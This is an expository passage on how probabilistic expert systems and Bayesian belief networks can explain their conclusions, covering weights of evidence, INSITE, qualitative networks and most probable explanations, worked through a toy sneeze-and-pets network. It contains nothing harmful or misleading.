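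Pathfinder used bars to show how a finding would change the relative probability of two diseases. In the consultation that Heckerman and colleagues describe, a pathologist has reported that follicles (round clusters of cells) fill more than 90 percent of the lymph-node section, lie back to back and show prominent polarity. The two most probable diseases are now an early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of the follicles. The program recommends looking for monocytoid cells, and when the pathologist asks why, it displays a bar for each possible result. If the cells are absent, hyperplasia becomes slightly more probable relative to AIDS, and if they are present or prominent, it becomes much less probable. If they are confluent (run together), the relative probability does not change.

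Heckerman defines the bars in his 1991 book *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* as likelihood ratios between the two leading diseases, given everything the user has already observed. Finding monocytoid cells raises the odds of AIDS relative to hyperplasia by a factor of more than 100, or over 4.6 nats. Because each ratio accounts for the earlier findings, the bars don't count shared evidence twice.

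However, a ratio between two diseases does not show how a finding affects the others. Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases, and a finding that favors neither of the top two over the other might make both much less likely than a third. For longer lists, Heckerman lets the system divide the diseases into two sets and compare the sets. This includes the other diseases, but a bar for a whole set does not show which diseases in it became more likely.

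### The order of the findings

*Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) proposes an evidence balance sheet for belief networks. It displays all the findings together, each with its weight of evidence for the hypothesis of interest. Lacave and Díez point out that the weights depend on the order in which the user enters the findings.

The sneeze network shows how large this effect can be. The prior of −2.44 and the total of −0.21 are the same in every case, so the three findings together always contribute +2.23.

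| Order of entry | Sneezing | Paw marks | Barking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | +2.53 | −1.10 | +0.80 |
| Sneezing, barking, paw marks | +2.53 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Barking, sneezing, paw marks | +2.53 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Paw marks, sneezing, barking | +1.43 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Either order of the animals, then sneezing | +2.23 | 0 | 0 |

If Harry has sneezed and then hears the dog before he looks at the furniture, the barking has a weight of 0 and the paw marks have a weight of only −0.30, because he already knows of an animal that could have left them. A program that entered the findings alphabetically would attribute the whole change to the sneeze and none of it to the barking or the paw marks.

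The reason is that the rules of probability fix the weight of two findings together but not how to divide it:

W(H : E₁, E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁) = W(H : E₂) + W(H : E₁ | E₂)

The two divisions agree if E₁ and E₂ are independent both when H is true and when it is false, which is the assumption behind tables with fixed weights. Otherwise they can differ. After the sneeze, the paw marks and the barking have a combined weight of −0.30. This can be split into −1.10 and +0.80 or into −0.30 and 0, and both splits describe the network's probabilities equally well.

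Harry saw the marks before he heard the dog, so for him the first row of the table shows how much each observation should have changed his mind. A doctor who receives all the findings in one referral letter has no such order, so the weights she sees depend on the order in which somebody typed them in. She could group dependent findings into one row, such as "signs of animals, −0.30", but this only works for small groups, and even this group's weight would be 0 if she entered it before the sneeze.

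Averaging the weights over all possible orders removes the arbitrary choice. Game theorists divide a joint payoff among players in the same way and call each share a Shapley value. For Harry, the averages are +2.25 for sneezing, −0.28 for the paw marks and +0.27 for barking. They add up to the correct total, apart from rounding, and treat every finding alike. But they are harder to interpret, because seeing the paw marks would not change Harry's log odds by −0.28 at any point. Averaging also takes a lot of computation, since ten findings can be entered in more than 3.6 million orders.

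### What if a finding were left out?

INSITE, a program Jacques Suermondt described in his 1992 thesis, avoids the question of order. It starts from the conclusion reached with all the evidence and calculates how that conclusion would change without a particular finding. Suermondt and Cooper designed it for users who are surprised by a conclusion, perhaps because some findings conflict or because the user disagrees with the people who built the network.

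INSITE needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. According to Lacave and Díez, Suermondt compared several and settled on cross-entropy. For a variable D with possible values dᵢ and evidence e, the effect of all the evidence is

H = Σ P(dᵢ | e) × ln [P(dᵢ | e) / P(dᵢ)]

This is the average logarithm of the factor by which each value's probability has changed, weighted by the posterior probabilities. To measure the effect of omitting one finding, the program replaces P(dᵢ) with the probability of dᵢ given all the other findings. Cross-entropy also works for a variable with many values, such as a list of six diseases, whereas log odds need a single hypothesis and its negation. The same change in probability produces a larger cross-entropy near certainty. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 gives 0.07 nats, over four times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.59.

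| Finding omitted | Probability of a cold without it | Cost of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Barking | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Paw marks | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The probability with all three findings is 0.45. Barking now ranks above the paw marks, although the paw marks had the greater weight in Harry's balance sheet (−1.10, against +0.80 for barking). Both rankings are faithful to the model. The balance sheet measures how much each finding changed the log odds when it arrived, and the paw marks arrived before Harry had heard the dog. INSITE measures how much the conclusion depends on each finding now that he has heard the dog. A user who sees only a list headed "most important findings" cannot tell which measure it uses.

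A cross-entropy is never negative, so it ranks the findings without showing whether each one raises or lowers the probability. INSITE reports separately which findings contribute to the result and which conflict with it. In Harry's case, the evidence as a whole raised the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.45. Without the bark, the probability would be lower than 0.45, so the bark contributes. Without the paw marks it would be higher, so they conflict.

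Omission costs do not depend on order, but the cost of leaving out two pieces of evidence together need not equal the sum of their separate costs. The omission cost is 0.07 for the barking alone, but only 0.01 for the barking and the paw marks together. Without either of them, the probability goes back to 0.52, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.27 that Harry reached when he had seen the marks but not heard the dog. Decisive evidence can also have an omission cost of zero. If a patient's file contains two copies of the same decisive laboratory report, removing either copy alone changes nothing.

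INSITE can catch such cases by omitting groups of findings as well as single ones, but the number of groups grows quickly, with ten findings giving 1,023. Lacave and Díez consider the program's main shortcoming to be its computational complexity, which grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows in the network. However, INSITE works with any method of computing the probabilities because it only compares results. It ranks the findings and also traces the paths through which they affect the conclusion.

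### Advice to act

A doctor cannot decide what to do from a probability alone. Heckerman and colleagues mention a patient whose probability of syphilis is 0.001. Antibiotics may still be appropriate, because the patient may prefer their harmful effects to a small chance of something much worse. A list of the evidence for syphilis would not explain the advice to treat, since nearly all the evidence is against the disease.

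Programs that use decision analysis, such as Gorry's, calculate an expected utility for each action. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome (how good or bad it is) by its probability, add up the products, and recommend the action with the highest total. Henrion and colleagues write that an analyst who only presents these totals and tells the client to choose the highest is unlikely to be effective. Clients need to understand why one option is better than another and which assumptions most affect the recommendation.

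The difference between two expected utilities is a sum, so a program can list its terms. Heckerman and colleagues describe a patient who has mononucleosis with probability 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, with probability 0.1. Treating him for Hodgkin's now would improve his chances if he has it, but would put him through an invasive treatment for nothing if he doesn't. Suppose treating now is 50 points better for him than waiting if he has Hodgkin's, and 4 points worse if he has mononucleosis (again, made-up numbers).

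| If he has | Probability | Gain from treating now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin's disease | 0.1 | +50 | +5.0 |
| Mononucleosis | 0.9 | −4 | −3.6 |
| Total | | | +1.4 |

The total is positive, so the advice is to treat, even though he probably has mononucleosis. The rows can be added in any order because he has one disease or the other, and each row covers a different case. A patient who dreads the treatment and rates its burden at 6 points gets a total of −0.4, so the advice for him is to wait. The table shows that these two patients agree about the medical facts but differ in what they want. This mattered for Pathfinder, whose utilities came from its main expert, Bharat Nathwani, although its makers thought they should reflect the patient's preferences.

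Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988) used such differences to explain advice from decision trees, which branch at every choice and every uncertain event. A tree can have too many branches to list, so a useful explanation must be limited to those that account for most of the difference between two options. Klein and Shortliffe (1994) broke the difference down by the decision maker's objectives. In the example, the 50 points might be 60 for a longer life minus 10 for the pain of treatment. This works only if the value of each outcome is the sum of separate values for each objective. If the patient's dislike of pain depends on how long he expects to live, the objectives interact, and the program cannot give each one a fixed share.

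A breakdown of the utilities does not show which findings led to the advice, and a finding's weight of evidence is a poor guide to its effect on the advice. With the first patient's preferences, treating now is better whenever the probability of Hodgkin's is above 0.074. A finding that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.5 has a weight of +2.20 and leaves the advice unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.1 to 0.07 has a weight of only −0.39 and reverses the advice.

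## Can the route from evidence to conclusion be told step by step?

Harry's balance sheet gives the bark a weight of +0.80 in favour of a cold. It doesn't include the fact that dogs leave paw marks, so a user can't tell from it what a dog has to do with a cold. To explain the connection, a program has to describe the steps through the network from the bark to the cold.

### One node at a time

Sember and Zukerman (1989), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, distinguish two levels of detail. A macro explanation follows the reasoning along a path or across the whole network. A micro explanation accounts for the change in belief at a single node, and their own method produces explanations of this kind. It relies on a formula of Judea Pearl's for the belief in one possible value b of a node:

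Bel(b) = α × π(b) × λ(b)

The causal support π(b) is the probability of b given the evidence that reaches the node through its parents. The evidential support λ(b) is proportional to the probability, if b is true, of the evidence that reaches the node through its children. The factor α makes the beliefs in all the node's values add up to 1. Multiplying the three applies Bayes' rule, with the evidence separated by whether it comes through the node's parents or its children.

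When a belief changes, the program reports which kind of support changed. The cold node has no parents, so its causal support stays at the prior of 0.08 throughout Harry's visit. The bark changes only the evidential support, which goes from 4.2 to 9.3 times as high for a cold as for no cold. A micro explanation would therefore be that belief in a cold increased because its evidential support increased.

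Most of Sember and Zukerman's work went into cases where the result would surprise the reader. They assume that if the causal support for a hypothesis rises while the evidential support stays the same, the reader expects belief in it to rise too. With only two hypotheses it always does, but with three it may fall, as in their example:

| Hypothesis | Causal support | Evidential support | Belief |
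|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.30, then 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.45, then 0.43 |
| b₂ | 0.38, then 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.54, then 0.57 |
| b₃ | 0.32, then 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.005, then 0.003 |

According to the program's explanation, the evidence against b₃ is overwhelming, which leaves b₁ and b₂ as the only serious alternatives. Causal support has grown by over 20 percent for b₂ but by only 10 percent for b₁, so belief in b₁ must fall.

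If the evidence counts against b₃ less decisively, the program's explanation temporarily treats b₃ as ruled out. In another version of the example, belief in b₁ stays at 0.16 although its causal support rises. Without b₃, belief in b₁ would have fallen from 0.19 to 0.18. The program describes this fall and then includes b₃ again. Because b₃ has lost causal support, b₁ gains relative to it, and this gain cancels the fall.

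When there are more than three hypotheses, the program sets aside those with little evidential support and uses the others to explain the change. Sember and Zukerman accept that such explanations are "concocted", since they pick out one aspect of the calculation and ignore others that may matter. A complete account of every pair of hypotheses would be much longer. Sember and Zukerman report that users with different backgrounds in probability seemed satisfied, but that the method still needed extensive testing.

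Lacave and Díez point out that the method works only for polytrees, networks in which at most one path joins any two nodes (ignoring the direction of the arrows). Models of real problems almost always have loops. The formula requires each finding to reach the node through its parents or its children, but not both. The sneeze network meets this requirement. But suppose people who keep a dog are also more likely to keep a cat, and the builder adds an arrow from dog to cat. The bark now reaches the cat node through its parent, the dog, and also through its child, the paw marks, which the dog may have left. Whether there is a dog affects both the causal support for a cat and how strongly the marks support one, so the program can no longer work out the two kinds of support separately and multiply them.

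Even without a loop, "its evidential support has increased" doesn't tell Harry about the dog. He needs the whole path.

### Signs instead of numbers

Some of the volunteers who thought aloud about Harry's story worked from one event to the next, judging whether each had become more or less likely, while others compared complete stories of what might have happened. Henrion and Druzdzel wanted a program that could explain its reasoning event by event, so they turned to qualitative probabilistic networks, which Michael Wellman had developed at MIT. These are belief networks whose numbers are replaced by signs that show whether one variable makes another more or less likely. In *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Wellman admits that they give much weaker conclusions than complete probabilities would, but he lists explaining probabilistic models among their uses.

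For yes-or-no variables, A has a positive influence on B if

P(b | a, y) ≥ P(b | not a, y)

for every combination y of values of B's other parents. With ≤ the influence is negative, and with = it is zero. If the direction differs between combinations, or nobody knows it, the arrow gets a question mark. Every arrow in the sneeze network is positive. A cold, for example, raises the probability of sneezing from 0 to 0.9 if Harry has no allergy attack and from 0.9 to 0.99 if he has one. Both increases get the same plus sign.

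The program multiplies the signs along a chain, so two negative steps make a positive one. Where two routes lead to the same node, it adds their signs. Two pluses give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, because the sign of the sum depends on which influence is larger.

Henrion and Druzdzel distinguish three types of inference that a program can chain together. Predictive inference follows an arrow from cause to effect, as when the presence of a cat makes an allergy attack more likely. Diagnostic inference goes against the arrow, as when an allergy attack is evidence of a cat. The sign is the same in both directions, because if A makes B more likely, learning B makes A more likely. Intercausal inference goes from one cause of an observed effect to another, as from the dog to the cat through the paw marks. Its sign is harder to find because no arrow connects the two causes.

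### The condition for explaining away

Suppose that A and B are independent causes of C and that somebody has observed C. If B is true, the odds of A are its prior odds times P(c | a, b) / P(c | not a, b). If B is false, they are the prior odds times P(c | a, not b) / P(c | not a, not b). Learning that B is true lowers belief in A if the first ratio is smaller than the second. Multiplying out the fractions gives Henrion and Druzdzel's condition for explaining away:

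P(c | a, b) × P(c | not a, not b) < P(c | a, not b) × P(c | not a, b)

If C has other parents, the inequality has to hold for every combination of their values.

For the paw marks, the left side is the probability of marks with both animals times the probability with neither, 0.775 × 0.1 = 0.0775. The right side is the probability with only a cat times the probability with only a dog, 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The condition holds, so a dog makes a cat less likely once Harry has seen the marks. For the sneezing, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so an allergy also makes a cold less likely, given the sneezing.

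For any two causes of strengths p and q in a noisy-OR, the right side exceeds the left by exactly (1 − leak) × p × q, which for the paw marks is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. The two causes therefore always compete once the effect is observed.

Causes can also support each other. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Suppose the probability of a fire is 0.9 with both and 0.01 otherwise. The left side is then 0.009 and the right side 0.0001, which reverses the inequality. An investigator who knows there was a fire has more reason to look for a match after finding petrol.

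When the effect is known to be absent, learning about one cause in a noisy-OR does not change the probability of another. If Harry had searched the furniture carefully and found no marks, hearing the dog would not have changed his belief in a cat. An unreliable report that the effect is absent, however, does link the causes. Suppose that, before Harry sneezes, his host glances at the furniture and says there are no marks, and that he is half as likely to say this if there are some. Harry's belief in a cat is then 0.079. If he hears the dog, it rises slightly, to 0.086, because the dog makes it more likely that the host has overlooked marks. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) gives the general result for a noisy-OR: learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely when there is indirect evidence for the effect, and more likely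 when there is indirect evidence against it.

The main purpose of that paper was to correct the condition itself. The 1990 version checks the inequality separately for each value of any other cause. Druzdzel and Henrion found that this isn't enough if nobody has observed the other cause. In their example, an effect C has three causes, A, B and X, with these probabilities:

| Causes present | P(C) if X is present | P(C) if X is absent | Average if X is as likely as not |
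|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| only one of them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

If X is known to be present, the products are 0.594 and 0.64, and if X is known to be absent, they are 0 and 0.04. The first product is smaller in both cases, so A and B compete. But if X has a probability of 0.5, the products are 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first is now larger, so each cause makes the other more likely. A program using the old condition would report that A explains away B when it actually supports B.

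If t is the probability of X, the left side of the inequality minus the right side is

−0.046t² + 0.274t(1 − t) − 0.04(1 − t)²

This expression is negative when t is 0 or 1, but positive when t is between about 0.13 and 0.85. The new condition requires that such an expression is never positive, whatever the probability of X. When X has more than two values, Druzdzel and Henrion state the same requirement in terms of a matrix, and they admit that testing it may take some trial and error.

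Noisy-ORs always meet the new condition, because an unobserved cause in a noisy-OR acts like a larger leak, and the causes explain each other away however large the leak is. The account of Harry's reasoning therefore holds. In a network with less regular probabilities, a program has to check the condition before it gives explaining away as a reason.

### From the bark to the cold

Harry has sneezed and seen the paw marks when he hears the dog. Henrion and Druzdzel's method accounts for the effect on his belief in a cold in four steps:

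1. The barking is evidence of a dog.
2. The dog helps to explain the paw marks, so they are weaker evidence of a cat.
3. With a cat less likely, an allergy attack is less likely.
4. With an allergy less likely to account for the sneezing, a cold is more likely.

The first step is diagnostic and the third is predictive, and both follow positive arrows. The second and fourth steps are intercausal and negative. The product of the four signs is positive, so the bark raises belief in a cold.

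The chain also shows why the bark's weight as evidence depends on what else is known. The second step would fail without the paw marks, and the fourth would fail without the sneeze, because two causes compete only when there is an effect that either could explain. Knowing an intermediate variable can also break the chain. If a test had already confirmed that Harry was having an allergy attack, the presence of a cat would no longer affect how likely he was to have a cold.

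Every step is true of the network's probabilities, so the account is faithful to the model. A program with access to the numbers can check this by comparing each variable before and after the bark:

| Step | Variable | Before the bark | After the bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | Cat | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Allergy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Cold | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The four sentences contain none of this. They show that a cold has become more likely, but not that its probability has risen from 0.27 to 0.45, or that it is still slightly less likely than not. They would also be true of a much smaller rise. If dogs left paw marks with a strength of only 0.05 instead of 0.5, the bark would raise the probability of a cold from 0.23 to 0.27. Henrion and Druzdzel acknowledge that signs give little guidance about the size of an effect. For a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient,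 the size may matter more than the direction. Printing the table beside the sentences would solve this problem for Harry, but it would bring back the numbers that the signs were meant to replace.

The 1990 method was limited to networks without loops and to yes-or-no variables. Druzdzel and Henrion extended it to networks with loops in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1993). In their algorithm, every node starts with the sign 0, and the program enters a plus at the new finding if it is true or a minus if it is false. Each node whose sign changes sends a message to its neighbours, including any other cause with which it shares an observed effect. The message is the node's sign times the sign of the link. The neighbour adds this to its current sign and, if the result is different, sends messages of its own.

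The process is fast because a node's sign can change at most twice, from 0 to plus or minus and then to a question mark. Earlier algorithms for qualitative networks simplified the graph as they worked, so they did not determine the effect on the nodes between the evidence and the conclusion. This process keeps the network intact and gives each node a sign, which a program can use to explain any path step by step.

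### When two routes disagree

In a network with a loop, a finding can make a conclusion more likely by one route and less likely by another. Adding an arrow from dog to cat creates such a loop in the sneeze network. The bark then makes a cat more likely because dog owners are more likely to keep cats, but also less likely because the dog accounts for the paw marks. The program adds a plus to a minus, gets a question mark for the cat, and passes it on to the allergy and the cold.

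With only the signs to go on, no program could do better. The table compares the original network with two versions that have the extra arrow:

| Probability of a cat with a dog | Probability of a cat without a dog | Cold before the bark | Cold after the bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The last two versions have the same signs, but the bark raises the probability of a cold in one and lowers it in the other.

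According to *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1999), this happens quite often in networks for real problems. A single conflict can also spoil much of the explanation. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2000) reports that a question mark spreads through most of the network even if only a very small part is truly ambiguous.

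Renooij and van der Gaag's remedy is to distinguish strong influences from weak ones. In their example, a patient who may have typhoid fever takes antibiotics. The drugs can cure the fever, which makes diarrhoea less likely, but they can also upset the bacterial flora, which makes it more likely. With only plus and minus signs, the combined effect is a question mark, meaning its direction is undetermined. Renooij and van der Gaag therefore have the network's builder choose a cut-off, which is 0.30 in this example. An influence is strong if it changes the probability of its effect by at least the cut-off, whatever the values of the effect's other parents, and weak if it never changes that probability by more than the cut-off.

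The antibiotics change the probability of typhoid by 0.34, so this influence is strong. The influence of typhoid on diarrhoea is also strong, while the two influences on the other route are weak. Along a chain, the changes in probability multiply. The route through typhoid therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the route through the bacterial flora raises it by at most 0.09. The program can determine that the antibiotics make diarrhoea less likely overall, but not by how much.

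The comparison works here because both routes have two steps. Two strong steps guarantee a change of at least 0.09, but a single weak step may produce a change of up to 0.30, so a short weak route could outweigh a longer strong one. The program therefore has to record the number of steps along with each sign, and it still leaves some conflicts unresolved.

Diagnosis causes a further difficulty because it runs from effect to cause, against the arrows. A rare disease may nearly always produce a fever, yet a fever may raise the probability of that disease only slightly. Unless the experts also supply the strengths of the reversed influences, the program can determine whether a diagnostic step raises or lowers a probability, but not whether it does so strongly.

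A noisy-OR can also make the distinction between strong and weak influences useless. In the sneeze network, a cold raises the probability of sneezing by 0.9 if Harry has no allergy attack but by only 0.09 if he has one. A cut-off between these two values would make the cold's influence neither strong nor weak. All the other influences in the network lie between the same two values. A cut-off of 0.09 or less therefore makes every arrow strong, and one of 0.9 or more makes every arrow weak, so neither helps with the conflict over the cat.

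*Pivotal Pruning* instead shows the user where the conflict is. The program looks for the pivot, the node closest to the new finding whose sign would settle the sign of the conclusion. In the sneeze network with the extra arrow, the pivot is the cat. The program can then give a conditional answer. If the dog's value as an explanation of the paw marks outweighs the tendency of dog owners to keep cats, a cat is less likely and a cold more likely; otherwise, a cat is more likely and a cold less likely. This is more useful to Harry than a question mark, because it shows him what he would need to know to settle the matter.

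A single arrow can also produce a question mark. A drug may help patients with one disease and harm patients with another, so its influence on recovery has no fixed sign. Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs*, give such an arrow a "situational sign", which shows its effect in the current state of the network. Once the user has entered values for all the variables that cause the ambiguity, such as the patient's disease, the influence has a definite direction.

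These methods are most useful to a builder who has drawn the arrows but not yet collected the probabilities. A finished probabilistic expert system can use its probabilities to calculate whether the bark raises or lowers belief in a cold. Renooij and van der Gaag mention two methods by Liu and Wellman that resolve any conflict this way. But a user who sees two opposing arguments also wants to know which one is stronger, so the program has to measure the strength of each route.

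### INSITE's chains of reasoning

INSITE, which ranks findings by how much omitting them would change the conclusion, also looks for the routes by which they affect it. According to Lacave and Díez, the program searches the network for chains of reasoning, which are the paths from the evidence to the variable of interest that matter given what the user has observed. It scores each chain by its importance to the result and determines whether the chain agrees or conflicts with the result. It then displays the chains on a drawing of the network, highlighting those that agree and shading those that conflict. It can also describe them in words.

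In the middle row of the last table, the bark raises the probability of a cold from 0.26 to 0.30. The display would highlight the route through the paw marks, which agrees with this rise, and shade the route along the arrow from dog to cat, which conflicts with it. In the original network, which lacks that arrow, the bark raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.45, so the conflicting route cancels most of the effect. The display lets a user see that the program took both arguments into account and that the first was stronger, whereas a qualitative network would show only a question mark.

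The four-step account requires the arrows to stand for causes, since "the dog helps to explain the paw marks" makes sense only if dogs leave paw marks. INSITE does not require this, because a chain of probabilistic dependence exists whichever way the builder draws the arrows. A user may still find the chain harder to follow if the arrows don't run from cause to effect.

The number of paths is one likely reason that the computation INSITE needs grows exponentially. Suppose a chain of reasoning splits into two routes that meet again at the next stage, and this happens 20 times in a row. This network has 61 nodes and 80 arrows, but each split doubles the number of paths, so more than a million lead from one end to the other. A program that scores each path separately has to score them all.

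Sign propagation needs less computation because it never lists the paths. It adds up the signs at each node as they arrive, so in the same network it needs only a few messages per arrow. However, it does not track how much each route contributes, so it cannot settle a conflict between routes.

A million chains would also be useless to a reader. INSITE lets the user adjust the level of detail, and BANTER, a later program for training doctors, keeps only the strongest and shortest chains. The chains that remain may account for only part of the change. If many weak chains all support a conclusion, showing only the strongest few makes it look less well supported than it is.

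## Can the most probable story serve as the explanation?

A chain of reasoning links one finding to one conclusion. Harry might prefer a story of what has probably happened, for example that he has no cold but a cat in the house has set off his allergy. Such a story covers all the variables together, and a program can look for it by finding the most probable assignment of values to them.

### Pearl's most probable explanation

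Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, begins by observing that people usually hold everyday beliefs without attaching degrees to them. For example, John reaches into the cupboard for cereal without estimating the probability that it is there. When he finds the cupboard empty, he decides that Mary must have finished the cereal at breakfast. Pearl wanted a program to be able to commit in the same way to a set of hypotheses that together account for the evidence.

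With e for the evidence, his most probable explanation is the assignment w* to the unobserved variables for which

P(w* | e) = max P(w | e), taken over all assignments w

A program computes the posterior of a single variable from the same joint probabilities. For a cold, it adds up the probabilities of all the assignments in which Harry has a cold. To find the most probable explanation, it picks the single most probable assignment. Pearl's algorithm for this passes messages along the arrows, much like his method for computing beliefs, but takes a maximum instead of each sum. The two methods take about the same amount of work.

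Choosing the most probable value of each variable separately may not give the most probable story. In Pearl's example, a circuit's output is on only if all three inputs are on. A technician finds the output off and the second input working. If the prior probabilities of failure are 0.45 for the first input and 0.40 for the third, the posteriors are 0.67 and 0.60, so each has probably failed. But the probability that both have failed is only 0.27, which makes this the least probable of the three possible stories. The most probable, at 0.40, is that only the first has failed.

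The same thing happens to Harry after he sneezes. A cold, a cat and an allergy each have a probability just above one half, but the probability of all three together is only 0.05. A program that reported the most likely value of each variable would tell him a story that is very probably false. The most probable explanation avoids this because it is a single possible state of affairs, so its parts can always all be true together.

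### How the best story can mislead

After the sneeze, only four combinations of cold, cat and allergy are possible:

| Cold | Cat | Allergy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | 0.477 |
| yes | no | no | 0.467 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.046 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.010 |

In the most probable assignment to these three variables, Harry has no cold. But the probabilities of the three rows with a cold add up to 0.52, so he more likely than not has one. The "no cold" assignment ranks first because all the probability of "no cold" is in one row, while the probability of "cold" is split among three.

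The order of the top two rows also depends on differences too small for any expert to judge. If the expert had put the prior of a cold at 0.082 instead of 0.080, the posterior would have risen only from 0.52 to 0.53, but the most probable story would have switched from the allergy to the cold.

Adding variables can also reverse the order. While Harry has not looked at the furniture or heard anything from the next room, the dog, the barking and the paw marks don't affect the probability that he has a cold, but the most probable explanation must still include a value for each of them. Adding "no dog, no barking" multiplies the probability of both leading stories by 0.9. Without a cat or a dog, the furniture most likely has no paw marks, with probability 0.9. With a cat, it most likely has marks, but with probability only 0.55. The cold story therefore ends up at 0.467 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.38, well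 above the allergy story at 0.477 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.24.

If nobody has seen the furniture, a program that computes a posterior adds the probability that it has marks to the probability that it doesn't and gets 1, so the furniture doesn't affect the result. A program that finds the most probable story keeps only the larger of the two probabilities. This puts a story at a disadvantage if its consequences are hard to predict, even when nobody has observed any of them.

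Pearl was aware of the problem and illustrated it with a "hasty daydreamer". A medical test gives this man an 80 percent chance of being free of a fatal disease. He imagines ten equally likely things he might do with his life if he is healthy, such as a trip to the Bahamas. Each healthy future then has a probability of only 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for the disease, so the most probable explanation of his test result is that he has the disease.

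Pearl defends the criterion when the best explanation is much more probable than the second best, and when somebody has to choose one definite action and all mistakes are equally bad, as in a multiple-choice examination. Harry's two leading stories are too close in probability for the first defence to apply. A doctor can seldom use the second, because missing a disease and treating a healthy patient are not equally bad. Pearl also advises giving the user the probabilities of the best and second-best explanations, which would at least show Harry how close they are.

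### Leaving out irrelevant variables

To deal with the daydreamer, Pearl restricts explanations to ancestors of the findings, the variables from which a path of arrows leads to something observed. Of these, the builder should include only the ones that matter for the user's practical concerns. The ancestors of Harry's sneeze are the cold, the cat and the allergy, so the explanation leaves out the unseen paw marks.

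Ancestors can also cause this trouble. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) discusses an example from Solomon Shimony about a Mr Smith, who is healthy with probability 0.8. If he is healthy, he spends his holiday hiking with probability 0.9, and he survives with probability 0.99 whether he hikes or stays at home. If he is ill, he stays at home with probability 0.8, and he survives with probability 0.9 at home but only 0.1 on a hike. Given that he survives, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, with probability 0.76. If the model's builder replaces "hiking" with 100 equally likely trails, each trail has a probability below 0.01. The most probable explanation is then that he was ill and stayed at home, with probability 0.15, even though the probability that he was healthy is still 0.84.

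Shimony (1991), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Explanation*, calls this fault overspecification. His remedy was to omit variables that are irrelevant to the evidence, and Lacave and Díez list three criteria he proposed. The strictest omits a variable if none of its values x affects the probability of the evidence, once the rest of the explanation w is given:

P(e | w, x) = P(e | w)

A looser version allows a difference of up to some tolerance δ:

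|P(e | w, x) − P(e | w)| ≤ δ

The third criterion, quasi-independence, keeps a parent only if it contributes more to the probability of the node it explains than its own prior probability.

Strict independence is enough for Mr Smith's case. If he is healthy, his chance of survival is the same everywhere, so the explanation can leave out his location, and "healthy" is the most probable explanation at 0.84, however many trails there are. Strict independence doesn't help in Harry's case, because an allergy attack slightly changes his chance of sneezing even when he has a cold, from 0.90 to 0.99, so the explanation still has to include the allergy.

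The looser criterion can remove it only with a suitable tolerance δ. Given a cold and no information about the allergy, the probability of sneezing is 0.907, and learning of an allergy changes this by 0.083. With δ = 0.1, the allergy drops out of the cold story and the cold drops out of the allergy story. Each story then has a probability of 0.52 (these sum to more than 1 because Harry may have both). With δ = 0.05, both variables stay, and the best explanation is again that he has no cold. Nothing in the network shows which tolerance is right, and Yuan and colleagues object that such settings are rather arbitrary.

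### Likelihood, prior and the most relevant explanation

*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013; first published in 1997) begins with the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that X explains E if learning X would have made E more probable to someone who did not yet know E. Chajewska and Halpern measure the power of an explanation by the ratio P(E | X) / P(E).

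They find several faults in this approach. Irrelevant details do not lower the score, since "a cold and no dog" makes sneezing exactly as probable as "a cold" does. A rare disease also scores as well as a common one if both make the symptom equally probable. Their own definition, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, therefore orders explanations by a pair of numbers:

(P(e | x), P(x))

Each explanation has two numbers, the likelihood of the evidence given that explanation and the explanation's prior probability. One explanation is better than another if it is higher on one number and no lower on the other. This rules out "a cold and no dog", which has a lower prior than "a cold".

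Here are the two numbers for some explanations of Harry's sneeze, together with a third measure that Yuan and colleagues propose:

| Explanation | Likelihood | Prior | Generalized Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.907 | 0.080 | 12.6 |
| Allergy | 0.907 | 0.080 | 12.6 |
| No cold, cat, allergy | 0.900 | 0.074 | 11.5 |
| Cold, no cat, no allergy | 0.900 | 0.072 | 11.3 |
| Cat | 0.740 | 0.100 | 10.3 |
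| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.990 | 0.006 | 7.4 |

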